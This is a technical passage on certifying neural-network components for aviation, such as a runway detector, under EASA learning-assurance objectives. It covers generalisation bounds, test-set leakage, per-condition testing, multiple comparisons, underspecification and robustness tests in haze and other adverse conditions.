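The simplest bound applies to a model that the developers fixed before anyone looked at the test images. Count each image as a success or an error, for example an error if a predicted runway corner is more than three pixels off. Hoeffding's inequality, a result about averages of independent quantities, then limits how far the error rate on *n* images can stray from the true one:

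P(*G* ≥ ε) ≤ 2 e^(−2*n*ε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, *n* is about 18,450. The formula does not include the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights needs no more images than one with a thousand.

The training images can't be used for this, because training chose the weights to perform well on them. The formula can account for such a choice if the number of candidates is known. When developers choose among *k* models using the same images, each model gets a share δ/*k* of the permitted risk, so 2/δ becomes 2*k*/δ. Choosing among twenty versions raises the requirement from 18,450 images to about 33,400, which is feasible.

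Training chooses among far more candidates. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and treating each as a candidate raises the requirement to about 111 billion images. That count is crude because many settings produce nearly the same behaviour. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way to count the behaviours instead. The VC dimension, *d*, is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can divide into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines on a sheet of paper can divide three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but cannot divide any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. For neural networks, *d* grows at least in proportion to the number of weights.

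EASA prints the resulting bound as

*G* < √( (*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n* )

Take a VC dimension of one million and a million training images. The term with δ is negligible, 2*n*/*d* is 2, and the bound is √0.693, or about 0.83. A network that makes no errors in training could then still be wrong on 83% of images in operation. (A common textbook version has an extra *d* under the root and gives 1.30, more than the largest possible error rate.)

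| Margin, at 95% confidence | Training images needed, VC bound with *d* = 1 million | Independent test images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 730 million | 185 |
| 0.01 | about 124 billion | about 18,450 |

A camera taking 30 pictures a second would need about 130 years to collect 124 billion images. The VC bound requires so many because it holds for every model in the family, with any training method and any data distribution. It must therefore also cover a network that has only memorised its training images.

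### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

Later theory tries to charge a model only for what it learned from the data. In the PAC-Bayes approach ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), developers choose a probability distribution *P* over the weights before they see the data. Training turns it into another distribution, *Q*, and the network draws its weights at random from *Q* when it makes a prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average error in operation is at most

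training error + √( (KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / (2*n*) )

The DLR auditors used KL divergence to compare proportions of data, but here it compares distributions over a network's weights. With 50,000 examples and 99% confidence, a divergence of 5,000 adds a margin of 22 percentage points to the training error, and a divergence of 50 adds 2.5. Even a very large network can have a small margin if training changes the distribution over its weights only slightly.

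Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy popularised the approach for neural networks in 2017, with a paper on computing "nonvacuous" bounds for networks that have far more weights than training examples. A bound is vacuous if every model satisfies it, such as a guarantee that the error rate is below 130%.

Compression bounds go back to counting candidates. If *b* bits describe a model completely, it is one of at most 2^*b* models, and the margin is roughly

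√( (*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*) )

Compressing the million-weight network from 32 million bits to 1,000 would cut the number of images required for a margin of 0.01 from 111 billion to about 3.5 million. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues took a similar approach in *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach* (2018), estimating how far a network could shrink from how well each layer tolerates small disturbances. However, the guarantee applies to the compressed network, and the aircraft may carry the original.

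Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, found a way to transfer it. They train a simpler surrogate network that has a tight bound of its own, run both networks on fresh images without labels, and count how often the answers differ. The original can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

error of original ≤ error of surrogate + rate of disagreement

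and an upper limit on each term gives an upper limit on the sum. They tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million weights. All the bounds below are upper limits on the original network's error rate at 99% confidence.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
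| Error on the test set | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Bound, surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Bound, PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Bound, compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Older bound based on the size of the weights | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |

These results improve on a vacuous bound, but much of their tightness comes from held-out data. For the random-subset result, the surrogate learns from part of the labelled images and is tested on the rest. The compressed ResNet18 first trained on half the training set. The bound penalises only the update that followed, which took up about 30 bytes and improved the network marginally, if at all. For PAC-Bayes, 60 or 70% of the training set was used in the first stage, and the divergence afterwards was only 1.62. In both cases the bound is close to an ordinary test of a finished network on images it had not trained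 on.

An ordinary test gives an even tighter bound. An error rate of 5.84% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is 584 errors. If the true error rate were above about 6.4%, the chance of seeing 584 or fewer errors would be below 1%. That limit is well below 17.36%. Bazinet and colleagues use the same binomial calculation for their disagreement counts and note that no tighter one exists.

Their method may be more useful for converting a trained network to run on the on-board computer. They stored each weight of two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, in 4 bits and could limit the increase in the error rate to about 2 percentage points. If the converted runway detector places the corners within tolerance of the original's on all of 10,000 independent images, the true rate of disagreement is below 0.05% at 99% confidence. This check needs no labelled images.

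Theorists have also extended compression bounds to much larger models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies them to large language models given further training on tasks with checkable answers. A tight bound requires describing the change in the weights with very few parameters, and it takes the model from before that training as given.

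*Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalisation measures, raises a deeper objection to a leading compression bound from 2022. Much of the bound's value comes from the compressed network's training error. That error is large, whereas modern networks often have almost no training error before compression. A tight bound may therefore reflect how well the network was compressed more than why the original generalises. The bound's complexity term also stayed almost flat as the training set grew, although more data should make learning easier. The compressed surrogate in the ResNet18 experiment also performed worse than the original, with a test error of 14.95% compared with 5.84%.

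### Measures that rank networks the wrong way round

A loose bound can still help developers choose between networks, but only if networks with lower complexity have smaller generalisation gaps. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Jiang and colleagues found that some complexity measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that scores better on them tends to do worse on new data. The MLEAP Consortium warns developers of the same problem with some norm-based measures, which add up the size of the weights.

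The usual loss function for classifiers helps explain why norms are misleading. The loss keeps falling as a network becomes more confident, even after it classifies every training image correctly, and larger weights produce more confidence. The norms can therefore keep growing while the test error stays level or falls. This growth also accounts for the absurd percentages in the last row of the table. An applicant who offers a small norm as evidence of a small gap should first have to show, on independent data, that small norms accompany small gaps for that kind of network.

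### Images from the same distribution

All of these bounds, including Hoeffding's, assume that the images are independent and come from the same distribution as the images encountered in operation. EASA therefore treats complete and representative data as a prerequisite for deriving bounds, so the bounds depend on the results of the data audit. Cima and colleagues call the match between operational inputs and the distribution identified during development "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data.

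The independence assumption fails easily with video. Suppose the 18,450 test images come from 62 approaches of about 300 frames each, and the network tends to get all the frames of an approach right or all of them wrong. The test then contains 62 independent results, and Hoeffding's margin grows from 1 percentage point to 17. Approaches to the same runway also resemble one another, which may further reduce the number of independent results.

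Even perfectly drawn data give only an average, which can hide complete failure in a rare condition. If the average error is at most *B* and a condition makes up a share *p* of operation, then

error in that condition ≤ *B* / *p*

Suppose fog accounts for 0.5% of the images that a car's pedestrian detector receives in operation, and a bound limits its overall error rate to 2%. The limit for fog is then 0.02 / 0.005, or 400%, so the detector could get every fog image wrong and still meet the bound. A bound on the average error rate does not limit the error rate in any condition whose share of the images is smaller than the bound.

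For the runway detector, low sun in haze occurs in one image in 100,000. To show from the average alone that the detector fails on at most 10% of such images, *B* would have to be one in a million, and a test would need about three million images without an error. If testers instead collect images of only that condition, the bound applies to it directly, and 29 independent images without an error are enough for the same claim at 95% confidence.

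### Bounds for a shifted distribution

A distribution shift occurs when operating conditions differ from those represented in the data, for example when an airline moves its aircraft to a foggier region. Bounds exist for this situation, but each replaces the assumption that the two distributions match with some other assumption.

If the developers know how the proportions changed, they can re-weight the test results, as Wiesbrock does with dogs and cats. This assumes that the network does equally well on old and new fog images, and it requires a larger test set. If fog rises from 0.5% to 5% of operation, each fog image counts ten times, and Hoeffding's formula in its general form requires a hundred times as many images, about 1.8 million for a margin of 0.01. The developers would need fewer images if they tested fog separately.

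Sometimes the developers know only that operation rarely departs from the tested distribution. If at least 98% of operation follows that distribution and the other 2% can be anything, the error rate rises by at most two percentage points. The 2% figure is hard to justify before the system has flown. The limit also gives no protection within the 2%, where the network may be wrong every time.

Labels from the new conditions would settle the matter. Without them, the method of Bazinet and colleagues works in the foggier region only if there is other evidence of the surrogate's error rate there. Engineers could run the original and the surrogate on unlabelled images from that region and count disagreements, but the surrogate's measured error rate comes from the old region. Two networks that learned from the same clear-weather images may misread fog in the same way, so they could agree and both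 be wrong.

For an ODD, the most useful assumption is probably that operation will consist of listed conditions in unknown proportions. The overall error rate then can't exceed the rate in the worst condition, however often each one occurs. The runway detector's checklist has 1,368 feasible combinations. A margin of 10 percentage points for all of them at once, at 95% confidence, requires 546 independent images of each, or about 747,000 in total. A margin of one percentage point requires about 75 million. This approach removes the need to forecast how often each condition will occur, but it depends on the checklist being complete and on the images within each combination being typical of operation. An unlisted parameter, such as a wet surface reflecting the sky, invalidates the result, and the test results won't reveal the problem.

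### What LM-04 and LM-14 ask for

LM-04 calls for the bound before training. After training, LM-14 requires the applicant to "verify the anticipated generalisation bounds using the test data set" and to record the evidence. Suppose the training error is 1% and the bound allows a gap of 5 percentage points. A test error of 3% on 18,450 independent images puts the true rate between about 2% and 4%, which is consistent with the bound. A test error of 9% would be inconsistent with it, because the bound allows at most 6%. Either the draw was unlucky or the training and test images come from different distributions, and with a small δ the mismatch is more likely. LM-14 is therefore at least as useful for checking the assumptions as for checking the mathematics. The check is worthless if the bound is very loose, since almost any network would pass if the allowed gap were 83 percentage points.

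EASA acknowledges that, for neural networks and other large models, the bounds are often too high unless the applicant has "an unreasonable amount of training data", though it does not rule out tighter ones. For now, it accepts bounds from the testing phase that do not depend on the model's complexity, such as Hoeffding's, but these require a large test set in addition to the training data. It expects both objectives to be harder to meet for models trained without labels, which is one reason it restricts those models to components with low assurance requirements.

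If the bound for LM-04 already comes from the test set, checking it against the same images for LM-14 provides no new evidence. The applicant would need a second independent set; otherwise, both objectives would rely on the same measurement.

Both objectives come from the March 2024 concept paper. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving toward requirements for specific domains.

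In the 2024 wording, neither objective requires a separate bound for each operating condition, so an applicant could satisfy both with one average over the whole ODD, dominated by clear days and clean lenses. Evidence covering haze, low sun and fog would then have to come from the stability and robustness tests under LM-12 and LM-13.

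## Tests on independent data in normal conditions

The stability and robustness tests build on a simpler test, in which verifiers run the finished model on data not used to develop it and count its errors. EASA asks for this measurement on the test set in objective LM-09, and for tests of the model against each of its requirements in LM-10. Most of the data come from normal conditions, because most operation takes place in them. The result means little unless the testers have settled several things before they run the model.

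### Setting the pass mark and drawing the sample

The pass mark is set before testing, because a team that has already seen a score of 98.7% can easily justify a pass mark of 98.5%. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how the inspection company TÜV Austria audits machine-learning systems. The developer writes down minimum performance requirements early, based on the system's purpose and any legal obligations, and refines them after a risk analysis. EASA also wants the expected test performance in the planning documents, but it leaves the figure to the applicant. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds of evidence that certification needs but does not specify how much is enough.

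A score above the pass mark can still be luck. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, the requirement is an accuracy of 90%, and a classifier gets 94% of its test cases right. The testers calculate how often a classifier with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least as well:

P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × 0.9^*i* × 0.1^(*n*−*i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

Here *n* is the number of test cases, *k* the number of correct answers, and C(*n*, *i*) the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*. For 94 correct answers out of 100 the probability is 11.7%, which is too high to rule out luck at the usual limit of 5%. For 188 out of 200 it is 3.2%, and the classifier passes. (Hoeffding's inequality also gives a sample size, but a larger one than necessary when errors are rare.)

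The auditors also want the sampling described in enough detail for an outsider to draw a comparable test set. For the runway detector, the description might specify approaches chosen at random from a year of flights by light aircraft, at airports drawn from a national register. A team that used whatever recordings it had would probably end up with approaches to its home airport in good weather. EASA prefers real data for the test set and accepts synthetic data as a complement, for example at the limits of the flight envelope.

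### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during development, so that the test score overstates how well the model will do on new data. For safety-related applications, EASA requires that the test set share no data points with the training and validation sets. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* similarly calls for test data that are disjoint from the learning data, but a data set can meet both requirements and still have serious leakage.

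NAVSIMv1 is a standard benchmark for software that turns a car's sensor data directly into a planned path. Its training and test sets share no scenes, but Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They redrew the split so that each district of the four cities belonged to only one set, which reduced this overlap to 0.2%. They then retrained four models on the new split and compared the old and new versions of each on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on these scenes, but the old version had often trained on other drives through the same places.

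| Model | Input | Score, original split | Score, geographic split | Scenes scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | cameras and lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% → 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% → 15.1% |
| DrivoR | cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% → 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP | only the car's own motion | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% → 30.1% |

The score runs from 0 to 100, and a plan that leaves the road gets zero. Ego-MLP serves as a control because it can't recognise a place, so its loss of 1.5 points reflects other differences between the two training sets. The other three lose 3.4 to 6.1 points. The last column matters more for a safety assessment, because DiffusionDrive and DrivoR fail outright about twice as often at unfamiliar places, although their average scores fall by only a few points.

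Two other results suggest that memory is the cause. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. It also draws a map of its surroundings, and the version trained on the original split drew roads that no camera could see. The accuracy of such a map is usually measured as the area that the predicted and true roads share, divided by the total area they cover. This version scored 0.65 on the hidden parts of the map and 0.66 on the visible parts, while the version trained on the geographic split scored 0.48 and 0.54.

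Testing each version on its own test set would have hidden most of the effect, because the two test sets differ in difficulty. DiffusionDrive would have appeared to lose 2.1 points and Latent TransFuser only 0.3. To measure leakage, testers have to keep the test scenes the same and change the training data.

Löwens and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, also in 2026, when they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and found no drop on a benchmark that consists partly of re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, which lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. The experiments used different models and different images, so both results may be right. Some of the 11-point loss may also come from having no training data from streets like Pittsburgh's, since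 even Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points.

The problem is older than NAVSIM. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja and colleagues (2023) found that every method they tested for drawing road maps from a moving car did much worse when the training and test locations didn't overlap. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a network for detecting pneumonia whose developers randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, so the same patients appeared in both the training and test sets. When the developers later split the data by patient, performance fell.

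How testers should separate test data from training data depends on the ODD. If the runway detector may be used only at twelve listed airports, it can legitimately memorise those runways, and testers need only reserve whole flights on separate dates. If the ODD includes any paved runway, the test set must contain runways that never appear in training. Test data can also leak into training during data preparation, for example when developers normalise image brightness using an average over all the images, including those in the test set.

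### Reporting by condition

Fog can disappear in an overall score just as the low-sun images did. Take a model that is right on 99.8% of images in clear weather and 70% in fog, and a test in which fog makes up 1% of the images:

0.99 × 99.8% + 0.01 × 70% = 99.5%

If 100 of 10,000 test images show fog, and a model makes about 20 errors in clear weather and 30 in fog, then 1% of the images account for 60% of the errors. Overall accuracy can rise while the model becomes more dangerous. If an update raises accuracy in clear weather from 99.8% to 99.9% but lowers it in fog from 70% to 61%, overall accuracy rises from 99.50% to 99.51%.

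Testers should report accuracy separately for each condition, along with the number of images. If a model is correct on 70 of 100 fog images, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy in fog is 60% to 79%.

### Testing many conditions at once

Every extra condition is another opportunity for a lucky pass. With a limit of 5%, a condition in which the model just misses the requirement passes about one time in twenty. If there are *m* such conditions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

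1 − 0.95^*m*

which is 64% for 20 conditions. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparison problem.

How much this matters depends on what the applicant does with the results. If the applicant removes every failing condition from the ODD and keeps the rest, the system will be used in the conditions it passed by luck. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. If the requirement is 99% accuracy and the test allows no errors, a single condition needs 299 images, and each of 20 conditions needs 597. LM-16 requires the evaluation to cover the runway detector's 190 feasible pairs of values, and each pair needs 821 images. The correction can be stricter than necessary when there are many tests, and statisticians have developed more efficient methods.

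If an applicant must pass every condition and can't drop any, the correction isn't needed to prevent a false acceptance. A model that falls short in one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that condition, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But this rule can reject good models. A model with 99.8% accuracy in every condition makes only a fifth of the errors that the requirement allows, yet it has a 55% chance of getting through 299 images without an error, and almost no chance of doing so in all 20 conditions.

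Larger tests that permit a few errors solve this. With 2,000 images per condition and up to 12 errors allowed, an inadequate model is no more likely to pass, and the 99.8% model passes all 20 conditions about 99% of the time. This takes 40,000 images instead of about 6,000. The test plan also has to rule out second attempts, because if testers draw new images for a failed condition and try again, an inadequate model's chance of passing that condition rises from 5% to almost 10%.

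### Using a test set more than once

A second evaluation on the same images is less reliable, so the plan should allow one final evaluation and provide for a new test set if the developers use the results to change the model.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*) trained 36,000 models on five tasks to measure the harm done by tuning on the test set. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, then selected one by its validation score and one by its test score. Selecting by test score raised the test score significantly in every task. But it brought no gain in 48% of the runs on CIFAR-10, nearly always because both methods picked the same version. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and task in the main analysis, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Selecting by test score barely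 changed the ranking of the models.

They conclude that selecting on the test set is relatively harmless when everyone does it. That may hold for research, where people mostly want to know which model is better, but a certification test compares one model with a fixed pass mark, often at a much lower error rate. Suppose 30 versions each have a true error rate of 0.1%. Each should make about ten errors on 10,000 images, but if their errors are independent, the one with the fewest will typically make about four. Its reported error rate is then less than half the true one. Models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same images, so the real effect is smaller. But developers who study individual test errors and collect new training images to fix them use far more information from the test set than this experiment did.

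### Rebuilt test sets

Researchers had been tuning models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

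Chance could explain about one point on ImageNet. Overuse of the old test sets seemed a likelier cause, but then the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. They lost the least. For CIFAR-10 the relation was

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

so every point gained on the old test set was worth about 1.7 points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the original ImageNet accuracies returned almost exactly.

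Later work attributes part of the drop to the labels. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one accepted answer. In hand-checked samples, this was true of 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, re-scored 315 models. If an image had three valid labels, they looked at the model's top three answers. This substantially narrowed the gap between the old and new test sets. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines the new ImageNet images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong. Another 36 models scored 23% on these images but 45% on the ones with verified labels, so some of the apparently hard images were mislabelled.

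These revisions make the models look better, but they don't make the test results more repeatable. Two teams followed the same procedure as closely as they could, and the same model's measured error rate was 17% on one team's images and 28% on the other's. The statistical margin on the new test set, only about one percentage point, accounts for random sampling but not for small differences in how people choose and label images. An applicant could estimate this extra uncertainty by having a second team build a smaller test set from the same written description.

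### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Two models can get the same score on independent data and still behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the test set. Arbitrary details of training then determine which model the developers get.

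They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. The number of infected people, *I*, changes at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *β* *I* *S*/*N* − *I*/*D*

where *β* is the transmission rate, *D* the number of days a person stays infectious, and *S*/*N* the share of the population that can still catch the disease. At the start this share is close to 1, so infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, and early data reveal nothing but that difference. With *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 5, the growth rate is 0.2 per day. With *β* = 0.25 and *D* = 20, it is also 0.2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first epidemic peaks with 15% of the population infected at once and the second with 48%.

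D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies images, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from a common starting point. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet images and on artificially degraded ones. The table gives the mean accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies.

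| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The copies scored almost identically on ordinary images, but the scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images. The two scores were not clearly correlated, so choosing the copy with the best score on ordinary images would not reliably give the best one for degraded images.

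The degradation was extreme, and nobody would deploy a classifier that is right 20% of the time. A second experiment, closer to practice, used ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies performed similarly on the four types of camera in the training data. Their performance varied more on a fifth type, where two copies whose confidence estimates had matched on the familiar cameras gave clearly different estimates. An aircraft maker that switches camera suppliers could face the same problem, and testing on the original test set would not reveal it.

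### Retraining as a check on the training process

Under EASA's objective LM-11, developers should analyse the stability of the learning algorithm. They do this by disturbing the training process, whereas for LM-12, which covers the stability of the trained model, they disturb the input image. They can retrain with new random starting weights, replace some of the training data, or add noise and labelling errors, and then compare the resulting models. A related objective, LM-07, requires evidence that the training is reproducible. EASA suggests methods such as *k*-fold sampling, in which developers divide the data into *k* parts and train *k* models, leaving out a different part each time.

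For the runway detector, the developers might train ten models with different seeds and another ten with a tenth of the training approaches replaced, then compare the corner errors in each condition. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, since the true standard deviation could be between 0.7 and 1.8 times the measured one at 95% confidence. Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser with three seeds on each split, which gave nine pairs to compare for each model. The loss from the geographic split appeared in all 18 pairs, so the finding doesn't depend on which of the seeds is used. For Latent TransFuser, the loss ranged from 2.8 to 4.9 points, so a single pair could have been wrong by a full point.

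LM-11 does not specify which test data to use for the comparison, and the choice matters a great deal. A developer who compared the 50 ResNet-50 copies only on ordinary images would find a spread of a tenth of a point and report that the training was very stable. The comparison needs to include the adverse conditions in the ODD.

When the spread is large, a particular model may still be good, but its test results are weak evidence about the next version, so every retrained version needs the full set of tests. A small spread does not prove that the models are right, because all ten retrained models may rely on the same shortcut, such as the hangar beside the threshold.

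### What a pass establishes

Passing a nominal test supports the claim that, at the stated confidence, one frozen model's error rate is below the pass mark on new data collected in the same way as the test set. This claim covers new runways if the testers reserved whole runways, but only new flights to familiar runways if they reserved only flights. It holds separately for each condition with enough images to pass its own test, but an overall pass gives little assurance about rarer conditions. The claim does not carry over to a retrained model. It also does not automatically apply to the version converted for the on-board computer, so EASA has the applicant repeat the evaluation on that version under objective IMP-08.

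LM-09 also requires the applicant to use the result in the safety assessment, which needs more than an error rate per image. For example, a runway detector might be wrong on 0.1% of images, with 300 images per approach. If the errors are independent, 26% of approaches contain at least one wrong image, but ordinary software can probably filter out an isolated jump in the runway's position. If the errors cluster, the detector could be wrong throughout one approach in a thousand, perhaps by steadily tracking a taxiway, and a filter would have no jump to detect. Testers therefore need to count failed approaches as well as failed images. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one approach in a thousand fails takes about 3,000 independent approaches without a failure.

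## Experiments in adverse conditions and with failed sensors

A random sample of landings contains little haze and hardly any broken cameras, so a network can pass the independent test without having met either. Testers therefore have to create the difficulty. They can alter existing images, record in bad weather, imitate a failed sensor, or search for the inputs that the network handles worst. EASA asks for tests in adverse conditions under LM-13, and again under objective IMP-10 for the version converted for the on-board computer. (ISO and IEC standards, as the MLEAP Consortium points out, use "robustness" both for this and for what EASA calls stability.)

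### Severity curves

A robustness experiment varies one condition in steps and keeps everything else the same. To test the runway detector in haze, testers could take 1,000 clear images in which they know the distance to every part of the scene, and calculate how each would look as visibility falls. Haze dims the light from an object and adds light of its own, so a pixel value *x* becomes

*x*′ = *t* *x* + (1 − *t*) *A*, with *t* = e^(−3*d*/*V*)

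where *d* is the distance to the object, *V* the visibility and *A* the brightness of the haze. When *d* equals *V*, 5% of the contrast is left, which is a common definition of visibility. The results below are invented, for a requirement that the network place the corners correctly in at least 95% of images.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 2 km | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 55% | 995 |
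| 5 km | 30% | 988 |
| 4 km | 22% | 970 |
| 3 km | 14% | 940 |
| 2 km (outside the ODD) | 5% | 610 |

These numbers form a severity curve when plotted against visibility. At 4 km the network meets the requirement. If the images are independent, its true success rate is above 95.9% at 95% confidence. At 3 km, the limit of the declared ODD, it falls short. A straight line between the two points crosses 95% at about 3.3 km, but the developer has evidence that the network meets the requirement only down to 4 km, and must either improve the network or narrow the ODD. The last row is outside the ODD but useful for the safety assessment, because it shows that performance collapses soon after the limit, so an error in the reported visibility could be dangerous.

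The same 1,000 images appear at every step, so the decline must come from the haze. The scale also has a physical unit, so testers can compare the point of failure with the ODD, which they could not do with a scale from "mild" to "severe".

Clear conditions are sometimes harder than poor visibility. In *Visual Marker Search for Autonomous Drone Landing in Diverse Urban Environments* (2026), simulated drones searched for a landing marker. Drones that flew a zigzag or followed a learned policy made more false detections in poor visibility, but those that flew a spiral made more in clear conditions, possibly because sunlit surfaces resembled the marker.

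### Combining conditions

A network can pass every test of a single condition and fail when two conditions occur together. If it is right on 97% of images at 4 km visibility and 97% of images with a low sun, it passes both tests. If haze and sun cause errors independently, it is right on only about 94% of images that have both. The real figure may be lower, because a low sun lights up the haze and raises *A* in the formula.

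The number of combinations grows quickly. With five steps for each of the runway detector's five parameters, the ten pairs make 250 combinations (10 × 5 × 5) and the ten triples make 1,250. At 1,000 images per combination, the pairs alone require 250,000 images, which is manageable for calculated haze but not for recorded weather. Testers can save effort by finding the step at which the curve for each individual condition starts to bend, then combining conditions around those steps. They should also add some combinations at random, since a condition that is harmless alone may do harm when combined with others.

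### Artificial corruptions

Many artificial tests are based on ImageNet-C, a set of altered ImageNet photographs introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It has 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in relative robustness between AlexNet and the later ResNet image classifiers. The newer networks made fewer errors on altered images largely because they made fewer errors on all images, and corruption raised their error rates by about as much as before.

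The review *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the criticism that such benchmarks often underestimate robustness, because the model has no prior information about a corruption, even one it encounters repeatedly. Haze usually lasts for a whole approach, so a landing aid could adjust to it. Because the weights stay frozen, this would have to be done outside the network, for example by correcting the contrast.

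The MLEAP Consortium ran severity tests on two of its aviation tasks. The first task used YOLOv5, a detector with more than 21 million weights, to find dents in photographs of aircraft. The consortium added blur, noise and brightness to 522 test images at intensities from 0 to 9. It measured average precision, which reflects both how many dents the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct.

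The score for one class of dent, dent_al, fell at most levels of blur. The score for the other, dent_lb, dropped sharply and then levelled off at around 30%. Both scores also fell under motion blur and added brightness. The MLEAP Consortium suspects that the training data contained too few examples of one class or that this class is harder to learn, and suggests training on altered images.

It is hard to say what these failures mean for operation because the intensity levels are not tied to conditions in a hangar. Each level of motion blur adds 10 pixels of smear, and a typical dent is 40 to 50 pixels across. From level 5 upwards, the smear is at least as long as the dent, and a human inspector might miss the dent too. Probably only the first level or two are relevant to operation.

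The detector also scored poorly on undisturbed images, at 52 to 54% for dent_al and 67 to 69% for dent_lb. The project's target was 95% accuracy, which is a different measure, but if a detector already falls short of its requirement on undisturbed images, testing can't find the level of disturbance at which it begins to fall short.

The second task, transcribing air traffic control speech, had the same problem. The target was a word error rate of 10%, where

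word error rate = (wrong + missing + added words) / words spoken

The consortium shortened 3,595 recordings in steps of 5%, so that at level 5 the speaker talks a third faster. Its two speech models, KALDI and Wav2Vec, performed fairly well up to that level. Beyond it, KALDI's performance declined faster than Wav2Vec's.

The consortium then tested speed and accent together. At normal speed, KALDI's word error rate was 91% for German speakers, 88% for Swiss-German and 90% for Swiss-French. Speeding up the recordings raised these rates to between 96% and 100%. Because the error rates were already so high at normal speed, the experiment can't show how accent and speed interact.

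A program can change the speed of a recording, but adding a new accent requires recording new speakers. For LM-13, the consortium therefore recommends statistical tests near the borders of the ODD and scenarios that only an expert would think of. For a pedestrian detector, its examples include people half hidden by a vehicle and people in Halloween costumes.

For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, the consortium considered special robustness tests unnecessary because the system's inputs are a few bounded numbers, so verifiers can cover the whole ODD, including its edge and corner cases. This argument does not extend to failed sensors, because a stuck altimeter can still deliver values within the declared range. The network may then give correct advice for an altitude the drone has already left.

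### Recorded weather and darkness

Tests on recorded conditions usually start with ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. It contains street scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow, along with corresponding pictures of the same places in normal conditions. Buildings and road layout stay roughly the same within each pair, but traffic and parked cars change, so the comparison is less controlled than with calculated haze.

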